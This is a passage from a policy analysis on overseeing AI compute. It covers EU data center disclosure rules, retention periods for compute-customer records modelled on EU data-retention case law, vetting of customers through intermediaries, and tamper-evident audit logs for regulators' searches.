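A frontier training run would barely show in the EU's data center electricity figures but would stand out in a small country's. The cluster of 33,000 H100s from the earlier examples would draw about 46 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of the servers and network, and would use about 110 gigawatt-hours over 100 days. EU data centers used 68 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), so the run would account for about 0.16% of the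 EU total. In a country whose data centers used 500 gigawatt-hours a year, it would account for more than a fifth.

The secrecy has been controversial because the hidden figures also matter to each site's neighbors. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll*, traced the confidentiality clause to nearly identical proposals by Microsoft and the industry association DigitalEurope. The clause goes beyond publishing aggregates by classifying each site's data as commercially sensitive, which helps officials refuse freedom-of-information requests. Ten legal scholars told the reporters that it may violate the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), reporters asked all 27 member states for the site figures, then complained to the committee that monitors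 the treaty.

Operators have a real interest in confidentiality. In colocation data centers, customers install their own servers in a rented building, and DIGITALEUROPE (2024) raised concerns about the security of the confidential data they would have to share with the building's operator. The regulation lets operators collect this data through an anonymous internal reporting system. A compute provider could use a similar system to count its tenants' chips without listing how many each tenant has, although the same small-number problem would recur in a building with only three tenants.

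Confidentiality has not led every data center to report its data either. Only 36% of those covered by the rules do so, according to Mreža's *Američke tehnološke tvrtke lobiranjem izborile tajnost emisija podatkovnih centara u EU-u*, which relays an investigation published by the Guardian. The published totals are therefore incomplete, and outsiders cannot tell which sites are missing.

In September 2026 the Commission approved a regulation that would release a little more information, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the member states. From August 2027, each reporting site would have a public label rating its energy and water efficiency. The energy rating is based on the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so readers can judge a site's efficiency without learning its size. InfoCom reports that the label would not show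 a site's total electricity use and that everything not on the label would stay confidential. This ratio protects commercial information well, but residents cannot use it to find out how much power the site takes from their grid.

### Questions that totals can answer

Totals are a good basis for planning. Grid operators and ministries need to know how much power data centers will draw in a region, and the name of each tenant would add little. The EU expects its data-center capacity to grow from 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 by 2030, and Kumar and Manning project much faster growth in AI compute worldwide. Growth that fast is visible even in heavily rounded figures, so an authority tracking the trend can use broad ranges and does not need noise. Adding noise to the twelve-firm total would be less useful, because a true rise from 1,000,000 to 1,300,000 in a year would appear as a decline in the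 published figures more than a quarter of the time.

An authority can also compare totals from different sources. If exporters' records show that 50,000 advanced chips went to a country but data center operators there report a total of 35,000, the authority has a reason to investigate. The missing 15,000 may be in storage, at unreported sites or in another country. It could compare the compute that developers declare with the amount that providers say they rented out in the same way. Neither comparison shows who is responsible for a gap.

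The authority cannot learn from protected totals whether a particular customer's run was lawful, and differential privacy quantifies this limit. Suppose an authority raises an alarm whenever the noisy figures look suspicious, and accepts a false alarm in 5% of cases. Differential privacy protects lawful and unlawful customers alike, so one unlawful customer can make an alarm at most e^ε times more likely. At ε = 1, the authority would detect that customer at most 14% of the time, however it analyzed the figures.

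A provider could avoid part of this problem by reporting exactly how many restricted companies use more than the permitted amount of compute. If the count is zero and credible, the authority learns only that every customer complies with that rule. If the count is above zero, the authority needs to know which companies are in violation. Either way, somebody has to check each customer against the rule before counting, and the authority has to trust that check.

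## How long may records on compute customers be kept?

Checking customers and measuring their compute use creates records, and old records can be useful to a competitor, a thief or a later government with other aims. A retention limit reduces that risk by requiring the holder to delete a record after a set date or period. The most detailed legal reasoning about such limits comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union, in a long dispute over telephone and internet records. Applied to compute, that reasoning supports keeping monthly usage totals for about a year, and keeping more only for customers that cross a threshold.

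### Phone records on everyone

After the 2004 Madrid and 2005 London bombings, the EU adopted the 2006 Data Retention Directive. It made telephone and internet companies keep records on every customer for six months to two years, for police to use in investigating serious crime. According to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework on retention*, the records had to show the source, destination, date, time, duration and type of each communication, the device that sent it and the location of mobile phones. They did not include the content of communications.

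The Court declared the directive invalid in April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. But the records showed whom a person communicated with, when, where and how often, and companies had to keep them even for people whom nobody suspected of a crime. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014) calls this a "particularly serious interference" with privacy and data protection, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. The judges also objected that the directive did not require a court to approve police access and set the same range of six to 24 months for every kind of data, however useful it was. They further found that it let companies consider cost when deciding how well to secure the records, and did not ensure that the records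 were irreversibly destroyed when the retention period ended.

Several governments kept or passed similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Swedish law with a six-month retention period and a British one that allowed up to twelve months. It ruled out general and indiscriminate retention but allowed targeted retention against serious crime (*The Members States may not impose a general obligation to retain data*, 2016). A targeted law must limit the types of data, the means of communication, the people and the period to what is strictly necessary. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a court or independent body must also normally approve access beforehand, and companies must store the data in the EU.

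### Where the Court loosened its position

The Court made its first large exception in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). A government facing a serious present or foreseeable threat to national security may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time, subject to independent review. The Court also let governments require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses to fight serious crime, and subscribers' identities to fight any crime. Exceptions like these can become routine. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) cites a scholar who observes that France has continuously affirmed a serious threat to national security since 1994.

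Germany instead required companies to keep traffic data for only ten weeks and location data for four, and it left out email. In *SpaceNet* (2022) the Court rejected this despite the short periods, because the law covered nearly everybody and even a few weeks of such data can reveal a great deal about someone's private life.

The Court was more flexible about airline passengers. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), it allowed authorities to keep every passenger's booking data for six months, but not for the five years Belgium had ordered. After six months, they may keep only the data of passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk connected with terrorism or serious crime. This two-stage rule is probably the closest legal model for compute records.

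The Court's 2024 ruling on Hadopi, a French agency that sent warnings to people suspected of sharing copyrighted films and music, went further than any of the earlier exceptions. It let governments require general retention of IP addresses even to fight ordinary offenses, provided that a "watertight" technical separation stops anyone from combining the addresses with other data to profile users. Hadopi could at first match addresses to names without a judge's approval, but it needed independent approval once repeated cases allowed it to link a named person to a growing list of works.

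Mildebrath and González Vidal report that some lawyers see the Hadopi ruling as a reversal, others as a refinement, and others as confined to its facts. In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, proposed extending the ruling's reasoning to all traffic and location data. According to Mondaq's *AG Opinion Flags New Data Retention Compliance Risks For Irish Telecoms*, this would shift attention from which data companies keep to how they keep them. Szpunar would still reject the Belgian law before the Court because it requires no real separation of the data and lets companies choose to keep some data longer, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). His opinion does not bind the judges, who began deliberating that month.

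The European Commission is considering a new retention law. Its 2025 call for evidence drew over 5,000 responses, many strongly opposed (Sickinghe, *Time to revisit data retention?*). The Commission had planned to finish an impact assessment by March 2026 but had not published it by July. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) describes the prospects for a proposal as uncertain because at least one influential member state has reservations. For now, national rules differ widely. Spain and Poland require twelve months, Italy in effect requires six years for investigations of terrorism and organized crime, and Austria has no general requirement.

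### The Court's tests applied to compute

Record retention is much easier to target for compute than for telephones. A large training run needs thousands of chips, and the provider knows who has them. With telephones, EU governments object that the police cannot know in advance who will commit a crime, when or where. By the earlier calculation, a customer that never has more than 320 H100s cannot reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a retention duty could exempt every customer below that number. The number of chips is an objective criterion directly related to the purpose of retention. The US proposal of January 2024, which would have required files on all foreign accounts to be kept for at least two years after their last use, would probably fail this test.

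Under strict necessity, a provider should keep a type of data only if oversight would fail without it. To find very large runs, it needs a customer identifier, the type of chip and the chip-hours for each month. It doesn't need a log of when the customer's engineers signed in and from which IP addresses. Such a log records individual employees' working hours and rough location, which makes it the compute record most like the telephone data in the Court's cases. For sanctions checks, the provider could mostly rely on a dated note that it checked the customer's name against the list and found no match.

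The retention period should also vary with the type of data. A provider that uses power and network readings to distinguish training from inference needs them only until it has classified the workload, perhaps for 30 days. It needs the monthly totals for longer, and the identity file for as long as the customer rents many chips. *SpaceNet* is a warning against relying on short retention periods alone. A competitor that obtains one day's records learns how many chips a laboratory rents, so a retention limit hides the laboratory's past growth but not its present size.

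Independent prior review is harder to apply, because a threshold report goes to the authority automatically, with no individual request for a judge to examine. The 2020 ruling, which dealt with a similar situation, allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic data only against threats to national security, with criteria fixed in advance and a person reviewing each positive result. Compute providers could easily meet the last two conditions by using a published formula and having an employee check each threshold crossing before reporting it. The authority would then need a court's approval to obtain the customer's monthly history or ownership file. The Hadopi ruling supports this division, since it required approval only when officials could build a fuller picture of a person.

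The Court's security requirements apply fairly directly to compute providers, although a provider with data centers on several continents might need a separate European system to keep records in the EU. To achieve the "watertight" separation, a provider would store identity files apart from usage totals, which would carry only a pseudonym. Critics of the Hadopi ruling think the Court underestimated how easily authorities can combine data. That criticism is stronger for compute, because a single provider holds both sets of records and has to join them when a customer crosses the threshold. Separation would therefore protect customers from thieves and curious employees, but not from the provider's management.

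### How far the Charter protects companies

The Court developed these tests to protect people's private lives, but most large compute customers are companies. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), it held that an organization can claim the Charter's rights to privacy and data protection only insofar as its official name identifies one or more natural persons. The case concerned EU rules that required governments to publish the names of everyone who received certain farm subsidies, with their municipality and the amounts, on a searchable website. A farming partnership in Germany that challenged the rules could claim these rights because its name contained its partners' names.

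The Court struck down rules on publishing individuals' subsidies, partly because they did not distinguish by amount or period. It upheld publication for companies, which already have to disclose more about themselves. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could invoke the privacy articles against a record of its chip-hours only if its name identified a person, such as its founder.

Companies have other, weaker protection. EU law has a general principle against arbitrary or disproportionate interference by public authorities in anyone's private activities, and the Court applied it in 2020 to a company that Luxembourg's tax office had ordered to hand over information. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-293/12, Digital Rights Ireland*, an Irish judge in that case went further and saw no reason why a right to confidential communication would not apply equally to corporate bodies. But a record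 of chip-hours is not a record of communications, and most of the telephone cases interpret a directive on electronic communications, which generally does not cover renting chips.

Therefore, an EU law could probably require providers to keep companies' usage totals for longer than the Court would allow for telephone records. The strict tests would be binding only for information about individuals, such as directors, owners and the engineers who sign in, but they are a sensible guide to design for all other records.

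### Totals instead of logs

A provider that counts compute over a rolling year, the look-back window described earlier, can keep twelve monthly figures for each customer, plus one for the current month. A single running total is not enough, because each month the provider has to subtract the month that has dropped out of the window. By comparison, a reading every minute from each of 33,000 chips over a 100-day run would produce about 4.8 billion entries.

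One number is enough if older use fades gradually instead of dropping out all at once. Each day, the provider multiplies the customer's total by 364/365 and adds that day's compute:

new total = (364/365) × old total + today's FLOP.

For steady use, the total eventually settles at 365 days' worth of compute, as it would with a one-year window. A 100-day run counts for slightly less than its true size, because by the last day the early use has begun to fade:

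1 + 364/365 + (364/365)² + … + (364/365)⁹⁹ ≈ 88 days' worth.

A run of 10^26 FLOP would thus appear as 8.8 × 10^25, and the provider would have to lower its threshold to match. Someone who sees the number once cannot tell a recent burst from long steady use, but daily access would let them work out each day's compute by subtraction, so daily backups would undo the protection. The number also doesn't show when a run took place, which investigators will need to know. Monthly figures are probably the better compromise.

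Each monthly figure counts toward twelve rolling yearly totals. Once the last of these has ended below the threshold, the figure can no longer contribute to a crossing, and the provider can delete it. If the customer crosses the threshold, the provider preserves the monthly figures, the ownership file and the record of which chips the customer had. If the authority does not open an inquiry within a fixed time, the records return to their normal deletion date. Several European countries use a similar "quick freeze", in which investigators order a company to preserve existing data, often for 90 days.

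Deletion is difficult because large companies keep backups in many places. A provider can solve much of this by encrypting each customer's record for each month with a separate key and later destroying the key, which makes every copy unreadable. Dan Boneh and Richard Lipton described the idea for backup tapes in 1996. For 2,000 customers and 13 months, the provider needs 26,000 keys of 32 bytes each, or less than a megabyte in total, so it can hold them in one secure device and leave them out of ordinary backups. It can also destroy the keys of customers below the threshold while keeping those of a customer under inquiry.

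Destroying a key does not erase data that someone decrypted earlier and saved in a spreadsheet or sent to the authority. An outsider also cannot easily verify that no copy of the key exists. More importantly, invoices will remain, because tax law in many countries requires companies to keep them for six to ten years. An investigator with a court order could use them to reconstruct a customer's chip-hours. The provider can delete only the material it created for oversight, such as links between affiliates, utilization readings and workload classifications.

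### The shortest useful period

The retention period has to cover the length of the run, the delay before the provider totals the month's usage, and the time the authority takes to act. If these are 100, 30 and 60 days, the first day's record is 190 days old when the authority requests it, so a six-month limit would be slightly too short. With the same delays, a one-year limit would be enough for runs of up to 275 days. Many runs are shorter than 100 days. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about 31 million H100-hours, equivalent to 78 days on the 16,384 chips used.

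When a crossing triggers preservation automatically, the authority's 60 days matter only for customers the provider did not report, for example because they split a run among several providers. In those cases the first clue may be the finished model, which can appear long after training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. After a 100-day run and the same seven-month wait, the first day's record would be about ten months old, and a one-year limit would leave the authority less than two months before the record was deleted. If the authority needed six months, the limit would have to be about 16 months. So twelve months is the shortest useful period for monthly totals, and 18 months covers almost any realistic inquiry.

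Export-control and banking law set much longer periods.

| Records | Period | Starts from | Duty to delete afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU telephone and internet records under the 2006 directive | 6 months to 2 years | The communication | Yes |
| German telephone and internet records in *SpaceNet* | 10 weeks, or 4 for location | The communication | Yes |
| EU airline bookings since 2022 | 6 months; up to 5 years with evidence of a risk | The airline's transfer of the data | Yes |
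| US export records | At least 5 years | The end of the transaction | No |
| EU records of dual-use exports (civilian goods with military uses) | At least 5 years | The end of the year of export | No |
| US sanctions records | At least 10 years | The transaction | No |
| US banks' customer identity records | At least 5 years | The closing of the account | No |
| EU banks' customer records | 5 years, extendable by up to 5 | The end of the relationship | Yes, for personal data |
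| Suggested: compute totals below the threshold | 12 to 18 months | Each month of use | Yes |
| Suggested: compute records after a crossing | Until the inquiry ends, at most 5 years | The crossing | Yes |

The retention periods for export and sanctions records reflect the time officials have to bring a case. The US Treasury doubled the period for sanctions records to ten years in March 2025, after Congress had extended the deadline for sanctions cases by the same amount. This reasoning justifies long retention for a customer that may have broken a rule, but it is much less convincing for the thousands of customers whose totals show they could not have carried out a reportable run. A new compute law would also have to state that its deletion dates override longer retention requirements, because companies subject to US export rules would otherwise have to keep some of the same records for five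 years.

### The investigators' case for longer periods

Most EU governments want telephone and internet companies to keep data for a year, and for at least six months, according to the Council of the European Union's *Presidency Outcome Paper* (2025). Some want longer periods for complex investigations. They argue that a "quick freeze", an order to preserve existing data, comes too late if the company has already deleted the data, and that the data companies keep for their own business are often incomplete. For example, a telephone company that offers unlimited calls has no need to record them for billing. Compute providers have a similar gap, since their invoices do not show how heavily a customer used the chips it rented.

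Some violations are also discovered late, for example when a customer turns out to have been a shell company or when, as described earlier, officials apply a new interpretation of a rule to past conduct. An automatic hold after a crossing does not help if nobody recognized the crossing when it happened.

Police mostly request recent data, which suggests that most investigations don't need older records, but their requests may also depend on how long companies keep data. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite figures from 2011 showing that around 90% of the telephone and internet data police requested was no more than six months old, and around 70% no more than three months. Investigators cannot get data that companies have deleted, and they may not bother to ask for it. A 2020 study found that police most often request data up to a year old in countries with mandatory retention, and data three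 to six months old elsewhere.

There is little direct evidence that retention helps to solve crimes. The first academic study of its effect on crime rates, published in 2026 and covering eleven EU countries between 2000 and 2019, found that crime fell once governments introduced retention, but only after at least a year, and apparently because of deterrence rather than more arrests. Deterrence could matter for compute too, since a company might decide against an illegal training run if it knew its provider would still have the records when the model came out. Records kept for 18 months would usually still exist at that point.

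The governments point out that old records can also clear people. A company accused of an illegal run in 2027 might want its provider's figures from that year to prove its innocence in 2031. The provider could make this possible without keeping everyone's figures, by giving each customer a digitally signed monthly statement of its chip-hours and then deleting its own copy on schedule. The customer could keep the statement for as long as it liked, and the signature would show that it had not altered the figures.

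## Can an intermediary vet customers and pass on only its conclusions?

A trusted intermediary could read customers' files to check whether the customers may lawfully rent compute, then give the regulator only its conclusion, such as "none of this provider's large customers has a restricted parent company". The government would then not see the customers' owners, invoices or plans. Every version of this design faces what Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem, because the regulator needs a reason to believe the conclusion.

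### Who could do the vetting

The compute provider is the obvious intermediary, since it already holds the billing and identity records. Heim and colleagues compare it to an airline, which checks passengers' identities and denies boarding to some of them, and to a bank, which has similar duties to prevent money laundering. In their proposal, the provider would confirm that customers had met reporting duties and cut off those that broke the rules. An outside auditor, a clearing house shared by the industry or an allied government could do the vetting instead.

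| Who vets | Who sees the raw data | What the regulator receives | Who pays | Who answers for a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The provider | A signed statement about all its customers | The provider, and so its customers | The provider |
| Auditor | The provider and the auditor | An opinion on the provider's checks, with any exceptions | Usually the provider | The provider, and the auditor if it was negligent |
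| Clearing house | Each provider for its own customers, the clearing house for everyone's | A pass, fail or risk grade for each customer | Member companies, through fees | Whoever the law or the members' contracts name |
| Allied government | The provider and the allied authority | A pass for a customer or a whole data center | The ally's taxpayers | In practice nobody, though the regulator can stop accepting the passes |

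By design, a pass reveals very little about a customer to the regulator. A fail is useful only if the customer is named, so the rules on unmasking discussed earlier apply. Risk grades protect customers less well than they seem to, because an official who sees that a customer scored four out of five will want to see the file to find out why.

Liability determines how carefully an intermediary works. US banking rules let a bank rely on another regulated institution's identity check, and the bank is not responsible for that institution's mistakes if its reliance was reasonable and it has a contract and yearly certifications. EU law also allows reliance but holds the relying bank ultimately responsible. Compute providers would prefer the US rule, but the EU rule would give them more reason to choose a strict clearing house over a cheap one.

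### Phone companies and the NSA

The best-documented attempt to leave sensitive records with companies is the US phone-records program that Congress created in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The National Security Agency (NSA) had previously collected records of a large share of Americans' calls and stored them for five years. From November 2015, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court each time it requested them. To get an order, it had to show a reasonable suspicion that a particular phone number or similar identifier was linked to international terrorism.

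The company then handed over the records of every call to or from that number, and of every call to or from the numbers it had been in contact with. If a suspect had been in contact with 100 numbers, and each of those with 100 others, the records covered about 10,000 numbers. In 2016 the NSA received 151 million records for 42 targets. In 2018 it received 434 million for 11 targets, involving some 19 million phone numbers or other identifiers. The totals include duplicates, but they are very large for a program meant to end bulk collection.

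In 2018 the NSA found that companies in its call-records program had sent it records it had no authority to receive. It could not separate these from the lawful ones, so it deleted all the records it had obtained under the program since 2015. More faulty records arrived later that year, and the agency shut the program down in early 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, reported in 2020 that the program had cost about $100 million. The NSA had written 15 intelligence reports from it. Two of them gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of those led to an investigation. The Board found no deliberate abuse. The program's legal authority lapsed in March 2020, when Congress did not renew it.

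The phone companies had little reason to prevent the errors, since the law reimbursed their reasonable costs and shielded them from lawsuits when they complied with an order. They also passed on raw records instead of conclusions. A compute regulator could ask a narrower question, such as "has any company owned by X had more than 760 H100s since March?", and accept a yes or no. This would avoid passing on most of the data, although someone would still have to monitor which questions the government asks.

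The second step in the phone searches has a close equivalent in compute. Under the November 2026 rule, a data center may have to find out whether its customers train models for restricted companies. If a regulator requested the client list of a software company with 500 clients, it would learn about 500 businesses because it suspected one. The intermediary could instead check the list itself and report only the number of restricted clients and the compute used for them.

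### Checking DNA orders without reading them

When an intermediary checks names against a secret list, somebody usually has to share either the list or the names. US airlines used to check passengers against the government's no-fly list themselves, so every airline needed a copy. In 2009 and 2010 the Transportation Security Administration took over the task. Airlines no longer need the list, but they now send the agency each passenger's name, birth date and sex, and it tells them whether to issue a boarding pass.

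The DNA synthesis industry has a system that avoids both. Synthesis companies make custom DNA to order, and a dangerous order could help someone build a virus. But an order may also be a trade secret, and a detailed list of what the screeners look for would help people evade them. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation. It works as follows:

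1. The company's software cuts the order into short pieces and turns each one into a code with the help of several key servers. The method is the one described earlier for customer pseudonyms, so the servers cannot read the pieces and none of them holds the whole key.
2. The company sends the codes to a database of hazards that SecureDNA has coded with the same key.
3. The database replies "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed and dated statement of how many pieces it checked and against which version of the list.

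Screening reveals to the database the length of the order and which coded hazard it matched, if any. It may also reveal that two customers ordered some of the same pieces. In a test on 67 million base pairs (the units of DNA) from companies in the United States, Europe and China, the system denied 0.41% of genes, and every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run. Philanthropic donors funded the project, and the developers took no government money to stay internationally neutral.

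Compute providers could use the same method to check their customers' legal identifiers against a confidential list of suspected front companies, without seeing the list or revealing their customers to the government. A limit on the number of queries would make it impractical to reconstruct the list by testing every possible identifier. A provider with 2,000 customers might get 3,000 queries a year, and would then need more than 600 years to test every identifier in the public LEI database. It could still test a hundred names it was curious about. A regulator could also compare the signed count of names checked with the number of customers the provider billed.

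SecureDNA also lets a laboratory that works with a dangerous virus attach a digital token, approved by its biosafety officer, to its order. The database then ignores matches with the approved hazards. A restricted company with a US license could similarly present a token for a set amount of compute without showing the provider its license application.

A SecureDNA-style check works only for problems that exact matching can solve. It can compare a DNA order against known hazards and their predicted variants, but deciding whether a new Singaporean company is really under Chinese control requires judgment about its shareholders, directors and money. Someone has to make that judgment before the company's identifier goes on the list, so the check would spread existing suspicions privately without finding new ones.

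The system itself must also be trustworthy. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found that the system's servers could not reliably verify which company they were dealing with, a weakness its developers have since fixed. The foundation also remains the single root of trust, because it creates the original key and issues the certificates that the rest of the system depends on. Sherman and colleagues add that no law requires screening. Members of the industry's voluntary consortium screen an estimated 80% of global DNA synthesis, according to Baum and colleagues, and a customer can take an order elsewhere.

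### TD Bank

For decades, governments have relied on banks to vet their own customers, even though those customers are the banks' source of income. In October 2024, TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate program against money laundering. It agreed to pay about $3 billion to US agencies. From 2018 to April 2024, its automatic monitoring skipped 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one of them gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

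Prosecutors traced the failure largely to cost. TD's management held the compliance budget roughly flat while the bank grew, although regulators and internal auditors had warned about the monitoring for years. The bank filed no alerts on the transactions that nobody monitored, which from outside looked the same as having nothing to report. A regulator that received only passes from a compute provider would have the same difficulty telling whether customers had been properly checked.

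A compute provider would be more tempted to overlook problems with any one customer, because it has far fewer customers. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier examples is a contract of roughly $160 million. A 20% profit would be $32 million. If a compute law copied the maximum civil fine in US export law, which can reach twice the value of the transaction, the fine could be $320 million. The provider would then expect to make money by ignoring a front company unless it thought its chance of being caught was above 10%.

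### What exists for AI chips

The Commerce Department briefly ran a program to vet data centers itself. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) broadened an older scheme for trusted foreign buyers to include data centers. Once BIS approved a company, US exporters could ship to it under one general authorization instead of many individual licenses (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The older scheme had already required applicants to accept on-site reviews by US officials.

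BIS did the vetting in this program, and the data center operator became a trusted intermediary for everyone who rented from it. BIS could withdraw its approval and slow the operator's supply of chips. That threat is a better incentive than a rare fine, but it depends on officials finding out about violations.

Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule removed the program. The rule keeps a narrower version of the idea for the United Arab Emirates, where advanced chips require a license unless the transaction involves only entities that the US government has approved in advance. Elsewhere, the chip seller, rather than the government, now has to judge whether the data center operator's customer checks are good enough, even though the seller profits from the sale.

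Nvidia, the largest of these sellers, appears to have set its own conditions before the rule came out. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, the condition applies only to future contracts, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. According to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*, Nvidia gave no written notice, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* reports that Nvidia has cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half this year.

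An operator can state a share of sales without naming any customer, but the share is a poor substitute for the legal test. An operator with 10,000 H100s could meet Nvidia's condition while selling 49% of its capacity to a single Chinese company. That would give the company access to about 77 million aggregate TPP, more than six times the threshold in the November rule. A condition passed on orally also leaves a regulator no document to examine. TechRadar reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 internationally but reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. The difference suggests that Chinese companies would pay well for access elsewhere, which puts considerable pressure on operators.

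State laws on auditors probably do not fill the gap. California's 2026 auditor laws and Illinois's audit requirement appear to cover companies that develop AI, not compute providers' customers. An auditor examining a developer already knows who the developer is, and would not come across a customer hiding behind a shell company. The auditor could still help with compute oversight by comparing the FLOP a developer has declared with its cloud invoices and telling the state only whether the two agree. This would add the check that self-reporting under SB 53 lacks, without sending invoices to the government.

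### Making a verdict checkable

Of the problems with using an intermediary, conflicts of interest have the best-tested remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who often reported illegal readings as legal. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants, published in 2013. For some of the plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

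A compute regulator could copy each part of this, with providers paying into a common fund and the regulator choosing the auditor. But few firms understand large AI clusters, and most of those probably want Google, Microsoft or Amazon as clients for other work. Barring auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit would reduce this conflict of interest, but fewer firms would be willing to do the audits.

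A clearing house creates a different risk because it puts every provider's customer files in one place. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people. A compute clearing house would hold far fewer files, but together they would show which laboratories rented chips, how many, where and when.

The clearing house could avoid holding most of this information if each provider kept its own identity files and sent only monthly FLOP totals under the shared customer codes described earlier. It could still add up a customer's use across providers and alert the regulator when the total crossed a threshold. Five Dutch banks built a similar system in 2020 that pooled pseudonymized transactions to look for money laundering that no single bank could see. The Dutch data protection authority later warned that a bill allowing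 much broader pooling would make mass surveillance by banks possible. Compute totals for a few hundred companies would be much less intrusive than records of millions of people's payments, although someone who stole the totals could probably still guess who the largest customers were.

The regulator still cannot check a pass that comes without the evidence behind it. It could re-examine a random sample of customer files, but sampling works poorly with so few customers. If an intermediary passes 100 customers, five of whom should have failed, a regulator that rechecks ten files has a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to open 45 files, nearly half of those the design was meant to keep private.

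Test customers are less intrusive, because the regulator can invent them. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman used this method when they posed as consultants and wrote to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification, and 22% included no request for any identity documents. A compute regulator could similarly send a provider or clearing house an invented customer with a hidden restricted owner and check the verdict. It would have to make the customer plausible, since even a lax provider would notice a new company asking for 10,000 chips.

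The intermediary could also commit to its evidence in advance. Each time it approved a customer, it would send the regulator a hash of the customer's file combined with a long random number. If a court later let the regulator see the file, the regulator could hash it again with the same number and confirm that nobody had changed it. This would not help if the file had been false from the start, but it would prevent an intermediary from fabricating evidence of its checks after a scandal.

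Nuclear inspections offer a model for relying on an allied government's vetting. Euratom, the EU's nuclear authority, inspects civilian nuclear material in the member states. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses Euratom's work but also takes its own measurements and draws its own conclusions from them. An American regulator could likewise accept a French authority's vetting of customers in France if it could join some of the inspections, though France would presumably want the same right in the United States.

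## How can the government's own searches be checked?

Even if providers or intermediaries keep most customer records, a regulator will hold some, such as threshold reports, and will be able to ask for others. An official could misuse this access, for instance by looking up a company to help a rival or gain leverage in a trade dispute. Intelligence agencies face the same problem on a much larger scale, and figures on two American programs, one for bank messages and one for emails and phone calls, give some idea of which controls work.

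### Six controls on one search

Suppose a large model appears that no developer has declared, and an official wants a provider's monthly totals for the customer who may have trained it. The controls would apply in this order:

1. The official enters a reason, without which the system does not run the search. The reason should name a case and a rule, because "national security" would fit any search.
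2. Somebody else approves the search in advance. A supervisor may be enough for a usage total, while an ownership file or the name behind a pseudonym should need a court.
3. The system logs who searched, when, for what and why, and how many records came back.
4. An outsider reads the log and can question or stop searches.
5. The customer learns of the search after a delay, for example when the inquiry closes.
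6. The office publishes yearly totals.

The later controls are necessary because people can get around the earlier ones by inventing a reason or forging an approval. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to keep a wiretap running on a love interest. If the telephone company had been able to look up each order in a log kept by the court, the forgery would probably have failed at once.

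### A log that shows tampering

An administrator can delete a line from an ordinary log without leaving a trace. The hash functions used earlier for pseudonyms can prevent this. Suppose a compute regulator's log has four entries:

- A: monthly totals of customer 17
- B: ownership file of customer 17
- C: all customers in Norway with more than 300 H100s
- D: monthly totals of customer 42

Nobody approved search C, and the official who made it wants to remove it. In a hash chain, the system hashes each entry together with the previous hash. Writing H(x, y) for the hash of x and y joined together, the chain is

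h₁ = H(A), h₂ = H(h₁, B), h₃ = H(h₂, C), h₄ = H(h₃, D).

The last hash depends on every entry. If the official deletes C, the chain ends in H(h₂, D) instead of h₄. The official could recalculate the chain to match the shorter log, so the method works only if somebody outside the office already has h₄. The office could send its latest hash, usually 32 bytes, to an ombudsman every evening.

To confirm that A is in the chain, the ombudsman has to read B, C and D as well. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle described in 1979, avoids this. The system hashes each entry separately to get a, b, c and d, and then combines the hashes in pairs:

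p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d), root = H(p, q).

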